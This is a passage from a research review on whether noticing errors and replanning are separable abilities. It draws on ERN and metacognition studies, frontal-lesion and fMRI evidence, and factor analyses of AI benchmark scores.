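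Clayson, Mcdonald and colleagues (2023), in *Registered replication report of the construct validity of the error-related negativity (ERN)*, repeated the comparison of three tasks with 182 people. People's plain ERN scores again correlated across tasks, but their subtracted scores did not, although these were consistent within each task. The researchers also could not show that the plain ERN was distinct from the N2, a wave associated with conflict between possible responses, or from the N1, an early response to seeing something. Scores for the error positivity (Pe), a slower wave that follows the ERN and that many researchers link to awareness of the error, correlated across tasks even after the subtraction. The Pe therefore offers better evidence than the ERN for a general ability to notice errors.

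Suzuki and colleagues tested more directly whether the ERN reflects the same thing in different tasks. They gave 93 students, all with a history of mental health treatment, four versions of the flanker task, which used arrows, faces, unpleasant pictures and pleasant pictures. Average ERN amplitudes correlated between versions at 0.42 to 0.69. The researchers also divided each task into five blocks of 60 trials and calculated an ERN for each block. A single factor could not account for the 20 scores, but a model with a factor for each task and a general factor above them fit well. Some of the variation that seems specific to a task may be due to when the task was done. Each version took about 15 minutes or more, so tiredness or a loose electrode could affect all the blocks of one task and none of another.

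The correlation seems to disappear when one task involves button-pressing and the other speech. In *Twisting tongues to test for conflict-monitoring in speech production* (Acheson and Hagoort, 2014), Dutch speakers did a flanker task and also read nonsense tongue twisters, such as "kag yeef yag keef", at a forced pace. Errors in both tasks produced an ERN, but among the 30 people with enough speech errors to analyze, the two amplitudes correlated at −0.17. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.50 to 0.20, which excludes correlations close to those Riesel and colleagues reported. But the speech measure was poor, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. People averaged only 16 speech errors each, and the errors fell at slightly different points in the syllable, which blurs the ERN.

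Even if ERN amplitude correlated perfectly across tasks, that would not show whether people who notice errors in one task notice them in others, because amplitude is not a count of errors noticed. Researchers average the voltage after the responses they score as wrong, whether or not the person noticed the error. Suzuki and colleagues describe several theories of what the ERN reflects, including a mismatch between the intended and actual response, continuing conflict between two responses, and a defensive reaction to having made an error. The defensive theory would explain why the ERN changes in size when money is at stake. If it is right, someone could have a large ERN because they mind errors more, without noticing more of them. *Flanker task parameters are related to the strength of association*, a meta-analysis, reports that the link between the ERN and anxiety is stronger when people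 respond with two hands instead of one, which would be odd if amplitude measured only noticing.

Acheson and Hagoort's recordings allow a rough check of whether people with a larger speech ERN catch more of their errors. Speakers corrected just over 30 percent of their errors aloud, as in "deh-tiff". The share that each person corrected correlated at 0.12 with the amplitude of their speech ERN. Because the ERN is a negative voltage, this means that people with larger waves corrected a slightly smaller share. With so few people, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, but nothing here suggests that the size of the wave is related to how many errors a person catches.

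### Slowing down after an error

People usually respond more slowly just after an error than after a correct response. This post-error slowing can be measured without electrodes, and because it is a change in behaviour, it is a little closer to replanning than the ERN is.

Slowing after errors is also harder to measure well. In *Context Specificity of Post-Error and Post-Conflict Cognitive Control Adjustments*, people alternated between tasks. Their slowing on trials where the task changed correlated at 0.46 with their slowing on trials where it stayed the same. In a smaller group who made many errors, the correlation was 0.71. Both figures compare two conditions of one experiment, so they are closer to a reliability estimate than to a correlation between different tasks. *Six- to eight-year-olds' performance in the Heart and Flower task* compares blocks with different rules for which button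 to press. The children's slowing after errors correlated at 0.28 between blocks, while their ordinary response times correlated at 0.62 to 0.75.

Slowing is a difference between two times, so it has the same weakness as a Stroop score. *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control* cites work by Hedge and colleagues in which difference scores often had only a third or a quarter of the variation of the times that went into them. Errors are also scarce. Suppose a person makes 20 errors and their response times vary by 100 milliseconds from trial to trial. Their average time after an error is then uncertain by 100/√20, or about 22 milliseconds. If people truly differ in slowing by 20 milliseconds, the reliability is

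20² / (20² + 22.4²) = 400 / 900 ≈ 0.44

A low correlation between tasks is therefore hard to interpret, and so is the slowing itself. In *Post-error action control is neurobehaviorally modulated under conditions of constant speeded response*, 22 people did a go/no-go task under constant time pressure. Their response time fell from 271 milliseconds before an error to 259 on the trial after it, then rose to 306 on the next. Response times followed the same pattern around trials on which people had correctly held back, but the later slowing was smaller (10 milliseconds instead of 35), so part of the slowing after errors was unrelated to having made an error.

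Slowing down after an error doesn't reliably help either. Among the six- to eight-year-olds, it was unrelated to accuracy. In the task-switching experiment, it did not significantly predict how well people adjusted after conflicting information, which is a different sign of flexible control. A child who slows down may be taking more care or may just be distracted by the error.

### How well confidence tracks accuracy

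For the third measure, people rate their confidence after each answer, and the researcher checks whether the ratings are lower for wrong answers. Metacognitive efficiency is how well these ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, after adjusting for how well the person does the task.

Efficiency builds on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of skill at the task itself. Suppose Anna sees two circles filled with dots and says which contains more. When the left circle does, she says "left" 84 percent of the time, and when the right circle does, she says "left" 16 percent of the time. The first proportion is her hits and the second her false alarms. The function z converts each proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations:

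d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) = 1 − (−1) = 2

Anna also says whether she is sure of each answer, and she is sure of 59 percent of her right answers. If her confidence used all the information behind her answers, she would be sure of only 14 percent of her wrong ones. In fact, she is sure of 36 percent of them. A person with a d′ of 1 whose confidence wasted no information would give ratings with these same percentages, so Anna's meta-d′ is 1:

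efficiency = meta-d′ / d′ = 1 / 2 = 0.5

If Ben has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 1, his efficiency is 1. He and Anna are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but his d′ is lower. Dividing by d′ matters because people who are good at a task find it easier to tell when they have got it wrong. Without it, a correlation between two tasks might show only that some people are good at both.

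In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues gave 181 young adults four tasks with 40 questions each. Participants remembered word pairs, answered general knowledge questions, compared circles of dots, and converted strings such as 7A5N2 into the sum of the numbers followed by the letters (14AN). The table shows how their scores correlated.

| Pair of tasks | Efficiency, everyone estimated together | Efficiency, each person estimated separately | Average confidence |
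|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Word pairs and knowledge | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Word pairs and strings | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Dots and knowledge | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Dots and strings | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Knowledge and strings | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The first column of figures comes from a hierarchical model, which estimates everyone's efficiency and the correlations at the same time, so that imprecise estimates for individuals count for less. The 95 percent interval lay above zero for five of the six pairs of tasks, the exception being word pairs and dots. Skill at the dots task correlated at −0.08 with skill at general knowledge, so skill cannot explain why efficiency correlated most strongly between those two tasks.

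Forty questions give a very rough estimate of one person's efficiency, which is why the first two columns differ so much. In Mazancieux and colleagues' simulations, the hierarchical model came closer to the true correlations than the other method with 40 questions, and the two did equally well with 400. However, they replaced their preregistered measure with this model after collecting the data, and it leaves wide intervals, such as 0.36 to 0.94 for the correlation between dots and knowledge.

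Benwell, Mohr and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, used a similar pair of tasks with more than three times as many questions in each. Their 473 participants compared boxes of dots and judged which of two countries had more inhabitants. Efficiency, estimated separately for each person, correlated at only 0.09 between the tasks, while overall confidence correlated at 0.52. Benwell and colleagues warn that estimates of efficiency may be noisier than those of confidence. But noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.69 to 0.09 only if the efficiency scores had a reliability of about 0.13. The true correlation is more likely to be well below 0.69.

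The correlation may also depend on the format of the question. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* (Lee, Ruby and colleagues, 2018) reports three online experiments, each with 100 people, that compared a visual task with a memory task. When people chose between two patterns in both tasks, efficiency correlated at 0.31. The correlation was 0.07 when people instead saw one pattern in the memory task and judged whether it had appeared before, and 0.09 when both tasks used a single stimulus.

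Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to "no" answers in the memory task, perhaps because it is hard to judge how sure to be that something is absent. The drop from 0.31 to 0.07 was significant only in a one-tailed test, so the effect of format is uncertain. If the effect is real, it matters for ordinary work, because a person checking what they have done usually has one result and must decide whether anything is wrong. The participant with the uncooked eggs in Tanguay and colleagues' study, for example, had to notice something she had not done.

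*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) compares a general capacity to a conductor overseeing a whole orchestra, and separate capacities to a specialized director for each section. The evidence points to a mix of general and separate capacities. Mazancieux and colleagues estimate that a general capacity explains between 7 and 48 percent of the variation in efficiency, depending on the pair of tasks, which leaves a large part specific to each task.

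*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* analyzes ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adults. Weak generality described the results best, with one cluster for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. A 2018 meta-analysis, as summarized by Mazancieux and colleagues, similarly found agreement among perceptual tasks but unclear results between vision and memory.

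Higher correlations come from closely related tasks. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, people's scores on a different measure of metacognitive ability correlated at 0.58 between choices of sooner or later rewards and choices involving risky lotteries.

Monitoring may also become more general with age. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* (2026) cites research in which children's monitoring of their own answers in arithmetic correlated with their monitoring in spelling at 0.42 by third grade, but not earlier. Executive function seems to become less general, going from one factor in young children toward several, so monitoring and executive function probably don't depend on the same maturing ability.

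### Why confidence is more general than accuracy of self-judgement

In nearly every study, people's average confidence on one task correlates well with their average confidence on another. In *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, this held among 326 people even though the program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone near 72 percent correct.

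One reason is that every answer contributes to average confidence, but efficiency depends on the contrast between right and wrong answers. Someone who gets 80 percent of 140 questions right gives only 28 wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

The other reason is that confidence ratings can depend on things other than the answer being rated. Some people avoid the top of any rating scale, and mood affects ratings across tasks. Benwell and colleagues found that people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression gave lower confidence ratings in both tasks, although they were no less accurate. People with more compulsive symptoms were more confident in both tasks and less accurate.

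To judge accurately whether a particular answer is wrong, people need evidence, much of which has to come from the task. For example, realizing that one has forgotten a word pair requires different information from realizing that one has miscounted dots. This fits Rabbitt's view that people notice errors because the original decision process continues after they respond.

General confidence therefore helps little in catching errors. A person who doubts every answer will flag more of their errors, but also more of their correct answers. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the general part of efficiency reflects how well people judge the difficulty of a question, so it may not be a skill at noticing errors either. A small difference in dots looks hard to everyone, and so does a question about an obscure actor. Someone who lowers their confidence on hard questions will score well on both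 tasks without detecting any particular wrong answer. On a long task, that person would know which steps to double-check, but might not see which one had failed.

### Whether noticing predicts replanning

These experiments give people little chance to replan, because each trial ends when they answer and the next one does not depend on it. Researchers can look only for small adjustments in the next response, and the ERN does not predict these consistently. In *Task-specific relationships between error-related ERPs and behavior*, which covers 180 people, the relationship between the ERN and the next response varied across the flanker, Stroop and go/no-go tasks.

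Banellis, Allen and Hoogervorst, in *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, asked 330 people to rate their abilities before and after tests of memory, vision and general knowledge. People who were confident in one area strongly tended to be confident in the others. But their revisions were specific to each ability and depended on how they had done on that test.

Efficiency also did not predict knowledge of what to do in difficult situations. In *Metacognitive Monitoring Predicts and Enhances Emotion Management Knowledge*, people whose confidence in a perceptual task tracked their accuracy more closely scored higher on a test of how to manage emotions. But efficiency, which takes skill at the perceptual task into account, was not significantly related to their test scores, so the first link may reflect general ability.

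Choosing what to restudy is closer to replanning, since a student who recognizes a weak answer can change what they do next. *A short-term longitudinal study linking adolescents' metacognition, learning, and social friendship networks* measured how accurately students judged their own answers and whether they chose to restudy the items they were least sure of. Students who judged more accurately tended to make better restudy choices, but the correlation was only 0.09 in size at the first test and 0.19 at the second, so the two measures shared less than 4 percent of their variation. Unreliable scores may partly explain these weak correlations. Students may also know which answers are weak and still prefer to reread material they like.

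## Evidence from brain injury and brain imaging

The low correlations between tests in healthy people may mean that noticing errors and replanning are separate abilities, or that the tests are too unreliable to show what the two share. Brain injuries can help distinguish these explanations. If damage removes one ability and leaves the other intact, the two cannot depend on exactly the same brain tissue, however strongly their scores correlate in healthy people.

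An injury that impairs one ability and spares another is stronger evidence that the two are separate than a low correlation is. Chance can produce a low correlation, but it rarely lowers someone's score from average to the bottom 1 percent on one test while leaving another unchanged. An injury also changes the brain directly, whereas a correlation only reflects differences that already existed.

A patient who fails one test and passes another may still have damage to a single capacity that both tests use, if one test needs more of it. If test A requires 70 percent of the normal capacity and test B requires 40 percent, a patient with half of it left will fail A and pass B. No patient could fail B and pass A in this case, so researchers look for a double dissociation, in which two patients show opposite patterns. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca,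 Parr and colleagues, 2010) describes strong double dissociations as "the exception rather than the rule" for executive functions.

Chance can also produce the striking cases that researchers pick out. If two tests measured exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, about 5 patients in every 100 would still score at least two standard deviations higher on one test than on the other. Retesting the patient guards against this. The location of the damage can also mislead, because strokes and tumours destroy neighbouring areas together. An area may seem responsible for a lost ability only because it lies beside the area that is.

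### The supervisory system

In the 1980s, the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed that people control their actions at two levels. Routine actions, such as filling a kettle, follow learned schemas, which compete, and the one that best fits the situation is selected. When a situation is too new or complex for any schema to fit, or when two schemas conflict, a supervisory system strengthens some schemas and weakens others. Norman and Shallice linked this system to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. They thought people needed it for both planning and troubleshooting, so a single system would handle replanning and much of error correction. Without it, a person could still follow routines but would tend to continue with whichever schema was strongest.

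In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Paul Burgess gave two tests to three people with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. One test was the original, 15-minute version of the Six Elements Test, which has six simple jobs. In the other, the participants ran errands on a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while spending as little as possible. All three had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on one task. Yet they scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of other frontal tests.

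Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not revive it later unless something in front of them prompted it. This would explain why standard tests such as card sorting can miss the problem. Card sorting gives constant feedback, but a shopping street has no cue for when to leave a shop. If so, the patients could use external feedback but did not notice for themselves that they had drifted from the plan.

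Researchers later called this pattern "strategy application disorder". People with it are disorganized and absent-minded and plan badly in daily life, but do well on standard tests. Good cases are rare. Head injuries from accidents tend to damage connections throughout the brain, so these three patients are better evidence that the abilities can be impaired separately than of which brain areas they depend on.

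### Goal neglect

Patients can also show goal neglect, which means disregarding a rule they know. *Binet's Error* describes the task that John Duncan designed to measure it. Pairs of letters and digits flash by, and the person reports only the letters on one side, ignores the digits, and changes sides when a particular cue appears. Stringent checks confirm that people understand and remember these instructions, yet they often fail to follow them.

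Someone who can explain the cue and still stays on the wrong side knows enough to notice the error but does not use that knowledge to change course. Some AI agents also notice an error and stay stuck. Friedman and Robbins report that Duncan's group found uniformly low correlations among frontal tests in people with head injuries, with goal neglect as the common element. Duncan nevertheless favours a unitary explanation. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues suggest in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996) that general intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes. On this view, goal neglect is a sign that those functions are weak.

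### Stuss's division of frontal functions

Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander came to the opposite conclusion after studying many patients with frontal injuries. They gave them simple tasks, such as tapping a rhythm, staying vigilant, switching and responding quickly, and compared patients by the location of their damage. Friedman and Robbins summarize the results as follows.

| Damaged part of the frontal lobes | Function affected | What the function involves |
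|---|---|---|
| Upper part of the inner surface | Energization | Starting a response and sustaining it |
| Right outer side | Monitoring | Checking performance and adjusting behaviour |
| Left outer side | Task setting | Linking stimuli to responses and organizing the steps of a task |
| Lower part of the inner surface | Keeping to the task | Holding on to the task's rules, perhaps despite distraction |

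A review of two decades of this research concluded that "there is no central executive" (recounted in Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues, 2024, *Basis of executive functions in fine-grained architecture*). The review also separated monitoring from metacognition, and assigned metacognition to the very front of the brain.

In this scheme, monitoring includes both checking and adjusting, so it covers noticing an error and responding to it. Working out a new plan seems to depend more on task setting, on the other side of the brain. Stuss and Alexander don't assign inhibition its own location because they think it arises from the other functions in combination. This agrees with healthy people's scores, which showed no separate factor for inhibition.

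But other researchers have not always found that location matters. Roca and colleagues grouped their patients by injury location, using four similar areas, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of 15 tests. On most of those tests, two of the groups contained only two or three patients, so the study could have missed even a large difference.

### How much of the deficit is lost fluid intelligence

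Duncan's group also asked how much of the trouble after frontal damage comes from a general loss of fluid intelligence. Roca and colleagues gave 44 patients and 33 healthy people a test of unfamiliar problems about geometrical figures. The patients were similar to the healthy group in age and in estimated intelligence before their injuries, but they now had an average IQ of 91 on this test, compared with 104 for the healthy group. They also made more errors in card sorting, with an average of 12.9 compared with 8.0.

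To test whether lower fluid intelligence explained the patients' extra card-sorting errors, the researchers used regression to compare them with healthy people of the same fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence correlated with card-sorting errors at −0.61. Based on the published figures, a gap of 13 IQ points would by itself produce about 4.2 of the patients' 4.9 extra errors, and the remainder was not significant. After the same adjustment, the patients' deficit was also no longer significant in a gambling task, in which people learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to avoid.

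Adjusting for fluid intelligence also made the verbal fluency deficit non-significant, although fluid intelligence explains less of this deficit. Patients listed 8 fewer words beginning with given letters, and the same calculation attributes only about 4.4 of those to fluid intelligence. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that another group of frontal patients remained significantly worse than healthy people at verbal fluency and the Stroop task after a similar adjustment.

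The card-sorting result concerns replanning more than noticing. In the version that Roca and colleagues used, the examiner announced each rule change, so people did not have to notice that the old rule had stopped working. The patients' skill at finding the next rule declined along with their fluid intelligence. Perseveration, the classic sign of frontal damage, did not make up a significantly larger share of their errors.

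In a second experiment, with 21 of the patients and 25 healthy people, deficits on five tests remained significant after the adjustment.

| Test | What the person does | Patients' average | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Tries five office jobs within 15 minutes | 585 seconds from the ideal division of time | 319 seconds |
| Hayling | Ends a sentence with an unrelated word | 3.9 out of 6 | 5.0 out of 6 |
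| Go/no-go | Taps after one tap by the examiner but not after two | 2.5 out of 3 | 2.9 out of 3 |
| Proverbs | Explains what proverbs mean | 1.8 out of 3 | 2.7 out of 3 |
| Faux Pas | Identifies tactless remarks in stories | 17.5 out of 20 | 19.1 out of 20 |

The Hotel test, a descendant of the Six Elements Test, had a correlation of only 0.25 with fluid intelligence. Patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe tended to have larger deficits unexplained by fluid intelligence across the five tests (absolute correlation 0.59). Roca and colleagues suggest that these deficits may partly have a common source, separate from fluid intelligence. Among the patients alone, however, the unexplained deficits on different tests had a median correlation of 0.14.

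The study also provides a test of Thomson's idea that general intelligence is an average of separate processes. Suppose a fluid intelligence score is the average of two processes, X and Y, and an injury lowers a person's X from 100 to 80 while Y stays at 100. Their fluid intelligence score falls to 90. A typical healthy person who scores 90 has about 90 on each process, so the patient should do worse than that person on tests of X but better on tests of Y. Roca and colleagues' patients did not significantly outperform healthy people of equal fluid intelligence on any executive test. This is only mild evidence against Thomson's idea, because the prediction applies most clearly to patients with damage in one particular area, and those groups were small.

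In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021) doubt that failing the Hotel test reveals the loss of any one ability. They gave 32 patients and 30 healthy people a shorter Hotel test, a set of questions about everyday dilemmas, and a switching test in which people did the same task 4, 6 or 12 times before an on-screen cue changed it. Patients took 0.66 seconds longer to respond to a switch after 12 repetitions than after 4, while healthy people showed no difference. The longer patients had been doing one task, the harder they seemed to find it to switch to another.

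On all three tests, the patients had deficits that fluid intelligence did not explain. But only 1 of the 10 correlations among their scores was significant, and the patients who did worst had damage scattered across the brain. Smith and colleagues argue that complex tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. If so, strategy application disorder may have different causes in different patients. The low correlations could also come from unreliable scores. The study also excluded patients with traumatic brain injury, which all three of Shallice and Burgess's patients had.

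### The multiple-demand network

Duncan's unitary account also draws on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. When people do hard tasks of many kinds, including perception, memory and holding back a response, much the same areas become more active. These areas lie on the outer side of the frontal lobes, in the insula (a fold beneath them), on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes further back. Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020) used scans of 449 people to identify the network's core, which has 10 areas in each half of the brain.

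Recordings from monkeys suggest how one network could serve so many tasks. Roca and colleagues say that in corresponding areas of the monkey brain, the same cells respond to different information depending on what the current task requires. Duncan proposes that the network holds a temporary model of the task, including its facts, rules and requirements. A person would need such a model both to notice that a step was wrong and to work out a better step.

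Lesion studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether the multiple-demand network is essential for fluid intelligence. Smith and colleagues found that patients with more damage to the network had lower fluid intelligence, with a correlation of magnitude 0.53. But Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested 227 patients and found deficits only after frontal damage, especially on the right. The deficits did not depend on whether the damage reached the multiple-demand network or how much of the network was damaged.

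The two groups measured damage differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Smith and colleagues measured the volume of damaged tissue inside the network, while Cipolotti and colleagues measured the percentage of each patient's lesion that lay inside it. By the second measure, a tiny lesion entirely within the network counts as 100 percent and a huge lesion half within it counts as 50 percent, even though the huge one destroys far more of the network. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, so the comparison between patients with and without such damage is also less sensitive.

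Even so, Cipolotti and colleagues are right that activity in a brain region during a task does not prove that the task depends on that region. For example, language tasks often activate both sides of the brain, but the damage that impairs language is usually on the left.

### Error signals and awareness of errors

Researchers most often trace the ERN to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes. The multiple-demand network includes this region, so error signals and general mental effort at least overlap in location. *A perspective on neural and cognitive mechanisms of error commission* also cites evidence for the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area. The rostral anterior cingulate, which lies further forward, also becomes active after errors, but less consistently. *Neural markers of errors as endophenotypes in neuropsychiatric disorders* links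 this region to judging how much an error matters emotionally.

Some neurons in the cingulate seem to link noticing an error with adjusting behavior afterwards. In *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009) recorded from single neurons in monkeys doing a Stroop-like task. Some neurons responded to errors and then responded more strongly than usual to the next warning signal. This stronger response was associated with fewer errors afterwards.

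Some earlier studies of people with cingulate damage found a much smaller ERN but did not ask patients whether they noticed their errors, while another found normal awareness but did not record brain waves. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, measured both the ERN and awareness of errors in seven men with damage to the rostral anterior cingulate and nearby cortex. The study compared them with seven healthy men and seven men who had damage outside the frontal lobes. Each man did 512 trials of the flanker task and said "correct" or "wrong" in Italian after every response.

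In the patients with cingulate damage, the early signal differed by only 1.8 microvolts between errors and correct responses, compared with 9.6 in the healthy men and 10.6 in the other patients. They still reported their errors about as well as the other groups. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, both patient groups scored 97.7 and the healthy men scored 99.0. The Pe, a later wave associated with awareness, was also comparable across the groups. But the patients with cingulate damage did not become more accurate on the trial after an error. Maier and colleagues conclude that people can become aware of an error without the early signal but need it to adjust their behaviour.

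This is one of the more direct pieces of evidence that noticing errors and adjusting after them are separable, but it is a single dissociation, because no one in the study adjusted well after errors he could not report. Scores were so close to perfect that the reporting task may have been too easy to reveal a mild loss of awareness. The patients also still had some of the early signal. After errors, their voltage was about as negative as the healthy men's (−3.7 versus −4.4 microvolts). After correct responses, the healthy men's voltage was positive but the patients' was still negative, so the patients' signal differed less between errors and correct responses. That smaller difference could have been enough for them to notice an obvious slip.

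The opposite combination, an error signal without awareness, occurs in healthy people. Maier and colleagues cite several experiments in which the ERN was as large after errors that people failed to report as after errors they reported. Other experiments found a larger ERN after reported errors, often when the stimuli were blurred or hard to tell apart. Poor visibility could explain this difference without the signal causing awareness, because someone who cannot see what the right answer was will produce a weaker error signal and be less likely to report the error. Researchers also find the difference more often when people judge every response than when they only report errors.

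The Pe follows awareness more closely, since it is usually larger after errors that people report. Its source is less clear. Some researchers have thought that both the Pe and rostral cingulate activity reflect the emotional importance of an error, but Maier and colleagues' patients had a comparable Pe despite damage to that region. With seven patients in each group, the study could have missed a moderate reduction.

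### Several executive functions in the same brains

Comparing brain areas across separate imaging studies is risky because the people and the tasks both differ. Assem and colleagues (2024) therefore scanned 37 people while each did three tasks in one session, all with pictures of faces or houses. For updating, people indicated whether a picture matched the one three steps back or, in the easy version, one step back. For switching, a coloured border showed which of two rules to apply, and in the easy version the rule stayed the same. For inhibition, people classified pictures but held back their response if a black circle appeared, and the easy version had no circles. For each task, the researchers subtracted activity during the easy version from activity during the hard one to separate the effect of the extra control from that of looking at pictures and pressing buttons.

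In individual brains, the three tasks activated overlapping areas within the multiple-demand network, but each task shifted the pattern toward a different neighbouring network. Updating shifted activity toward a network that is usually more active at rest, and switching shifted it toward one that directs attention to the outside world. Activity was often strongest on the border between the shared areas and the neighbouring network. Assem and colleagues think that specialized areas recruit the shared areas beside them, and that the combination produces each executive function.

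Saylik, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the unity and diversity of executive functions*, found a broadly similar result in 29 people who did four tasks with nearly identical words and numbers. All four tasks activated common frontal and parietal areas, while updating, inhibition and doing two tasks at once each activated some areas of their own. They blurred their images over 8 millimetres, compared with 2 in Assem and colleagues' study, so some of the overlap could be separate areas that the blurring merged.

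These patterns resemble the common executive factor and specific factors in healthy people's scores. But even a 2-millimetre cube of cortex contains hundreds of thousands of cells, and different ones could be active in each task. Lesions are better evidence that something general matters, because frontal patients who had lost fluid intelligence were worse at card sorting by roughly the amount that the loss predicts. However, the loss does not explain these patients' difficulty with the Hotel test. Low fluid intelligence also probably does not explain why Maier and colleagues' patients failed to improve after errors they could report, since all but one of them scored in the normal range on a set of tests that included reasoning.

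Together, the lesion and imaging studies therefore support a shared resource that works with more specialized processes, and are evidence against a single mechanism for both noticing an error and acting on it. They provide less evidence about replanning during a long task. In the imaging studies, an instruction or cue determined every switch, and Maier and colleagues' patients only had to respond to the next set of arrows. The Hotel test does require people to manage a plan, and they can check a covered clock whenever they like, but the score measures only how they divided their time. A patient who never looks at the clock can get the same score as one who looks, sees that she is late and keeps sorting coins.

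## Benchmark scores: how abilities correlate across AI models

Researchers can use factor analysis on AI models much as they do on people, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) as a test. Developers and independent testers publish scores for hundreds of models. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on very different ones, a single ability may explain all the scores, and error-noticing and replanning could be part of it.

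### One dominant factor

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than factors from random data of the same size usually do.

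Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger pattern in a smaller sample. The dataset covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks. These test general knowledge, grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, well above the 40 to 60 percent typical of *g* in people. (A component resembles a factor but also absorbs some of the variation specific to each test, so its percentage tends to be a little higher.)

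Some analyses find more than one factor. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for deciding how many to keep as on the data.

### When two tests of the same scores disagree

Zhu's own study, from August 2026, examined whether benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tool use measure anything that other benchmarks miss. These tasks are relevant because they give an agent the chance to make an error and recover from it. Zhu took scores from a public leaderboard for 12 benchmarks, four of which use such tasks. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, but only 96 had all 12 scores.

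In the structural test, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The second accounted for as much variation as 0.91 of a benchmark, well below the 1.57 that random data of this size can produce.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other 11, first using the model's average score and then using its scores on three factors. For the four work benchmarks, the average predicted 77.1 percent of the variation and the three factors predicted 80.8 percent. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. However, the three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to agent work. The average did better than the three factors when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods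 fit the data less well.

The two tests give different results because the structural test is harder to pass with 96 cases. It requires a factor to stand out from chance, while the predictive test requires only a small but consistent gain. A modest separate ability to correct errors could therefore exist without showing up as a factor in a sample of this size.

### Why the factor is weaker evidence than in people

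Unlike most people who take intelligence tests, AI models are related to one another. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on overlapping internet text, and optimize for benchmarks they know about. A sample of models from several years therefore has the same problem as the mixed-age samples of children in research on executive function.

The effect of release date alone can be large. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation in each core benchmark. Suppose it accounted for 60 percent in all five, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common. Each would correlate with release date at √0.60, so any two of them would correlate at √0.60 × √0.60, or 0.60. When five tests all correlate at 0.60, the first component's share of the variation is

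(1 + 4 × 0.60) / 5 = 0.68

Steady progress over time could thus produce a larger general factor than human intelligence tests do, even if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

Progress over time does not fully explain these correlations. After Krakauer removed the trend from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variation. When Zhu made a similar adjustment to the newer scores in a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for this change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

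Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. In Krakauer's explanation, developers all scaled up the same approach at first, then began to specialize, for example in long chains of reasoning or tool use. If so, the general factor partly reflects how similar the companies' methods were at the time.

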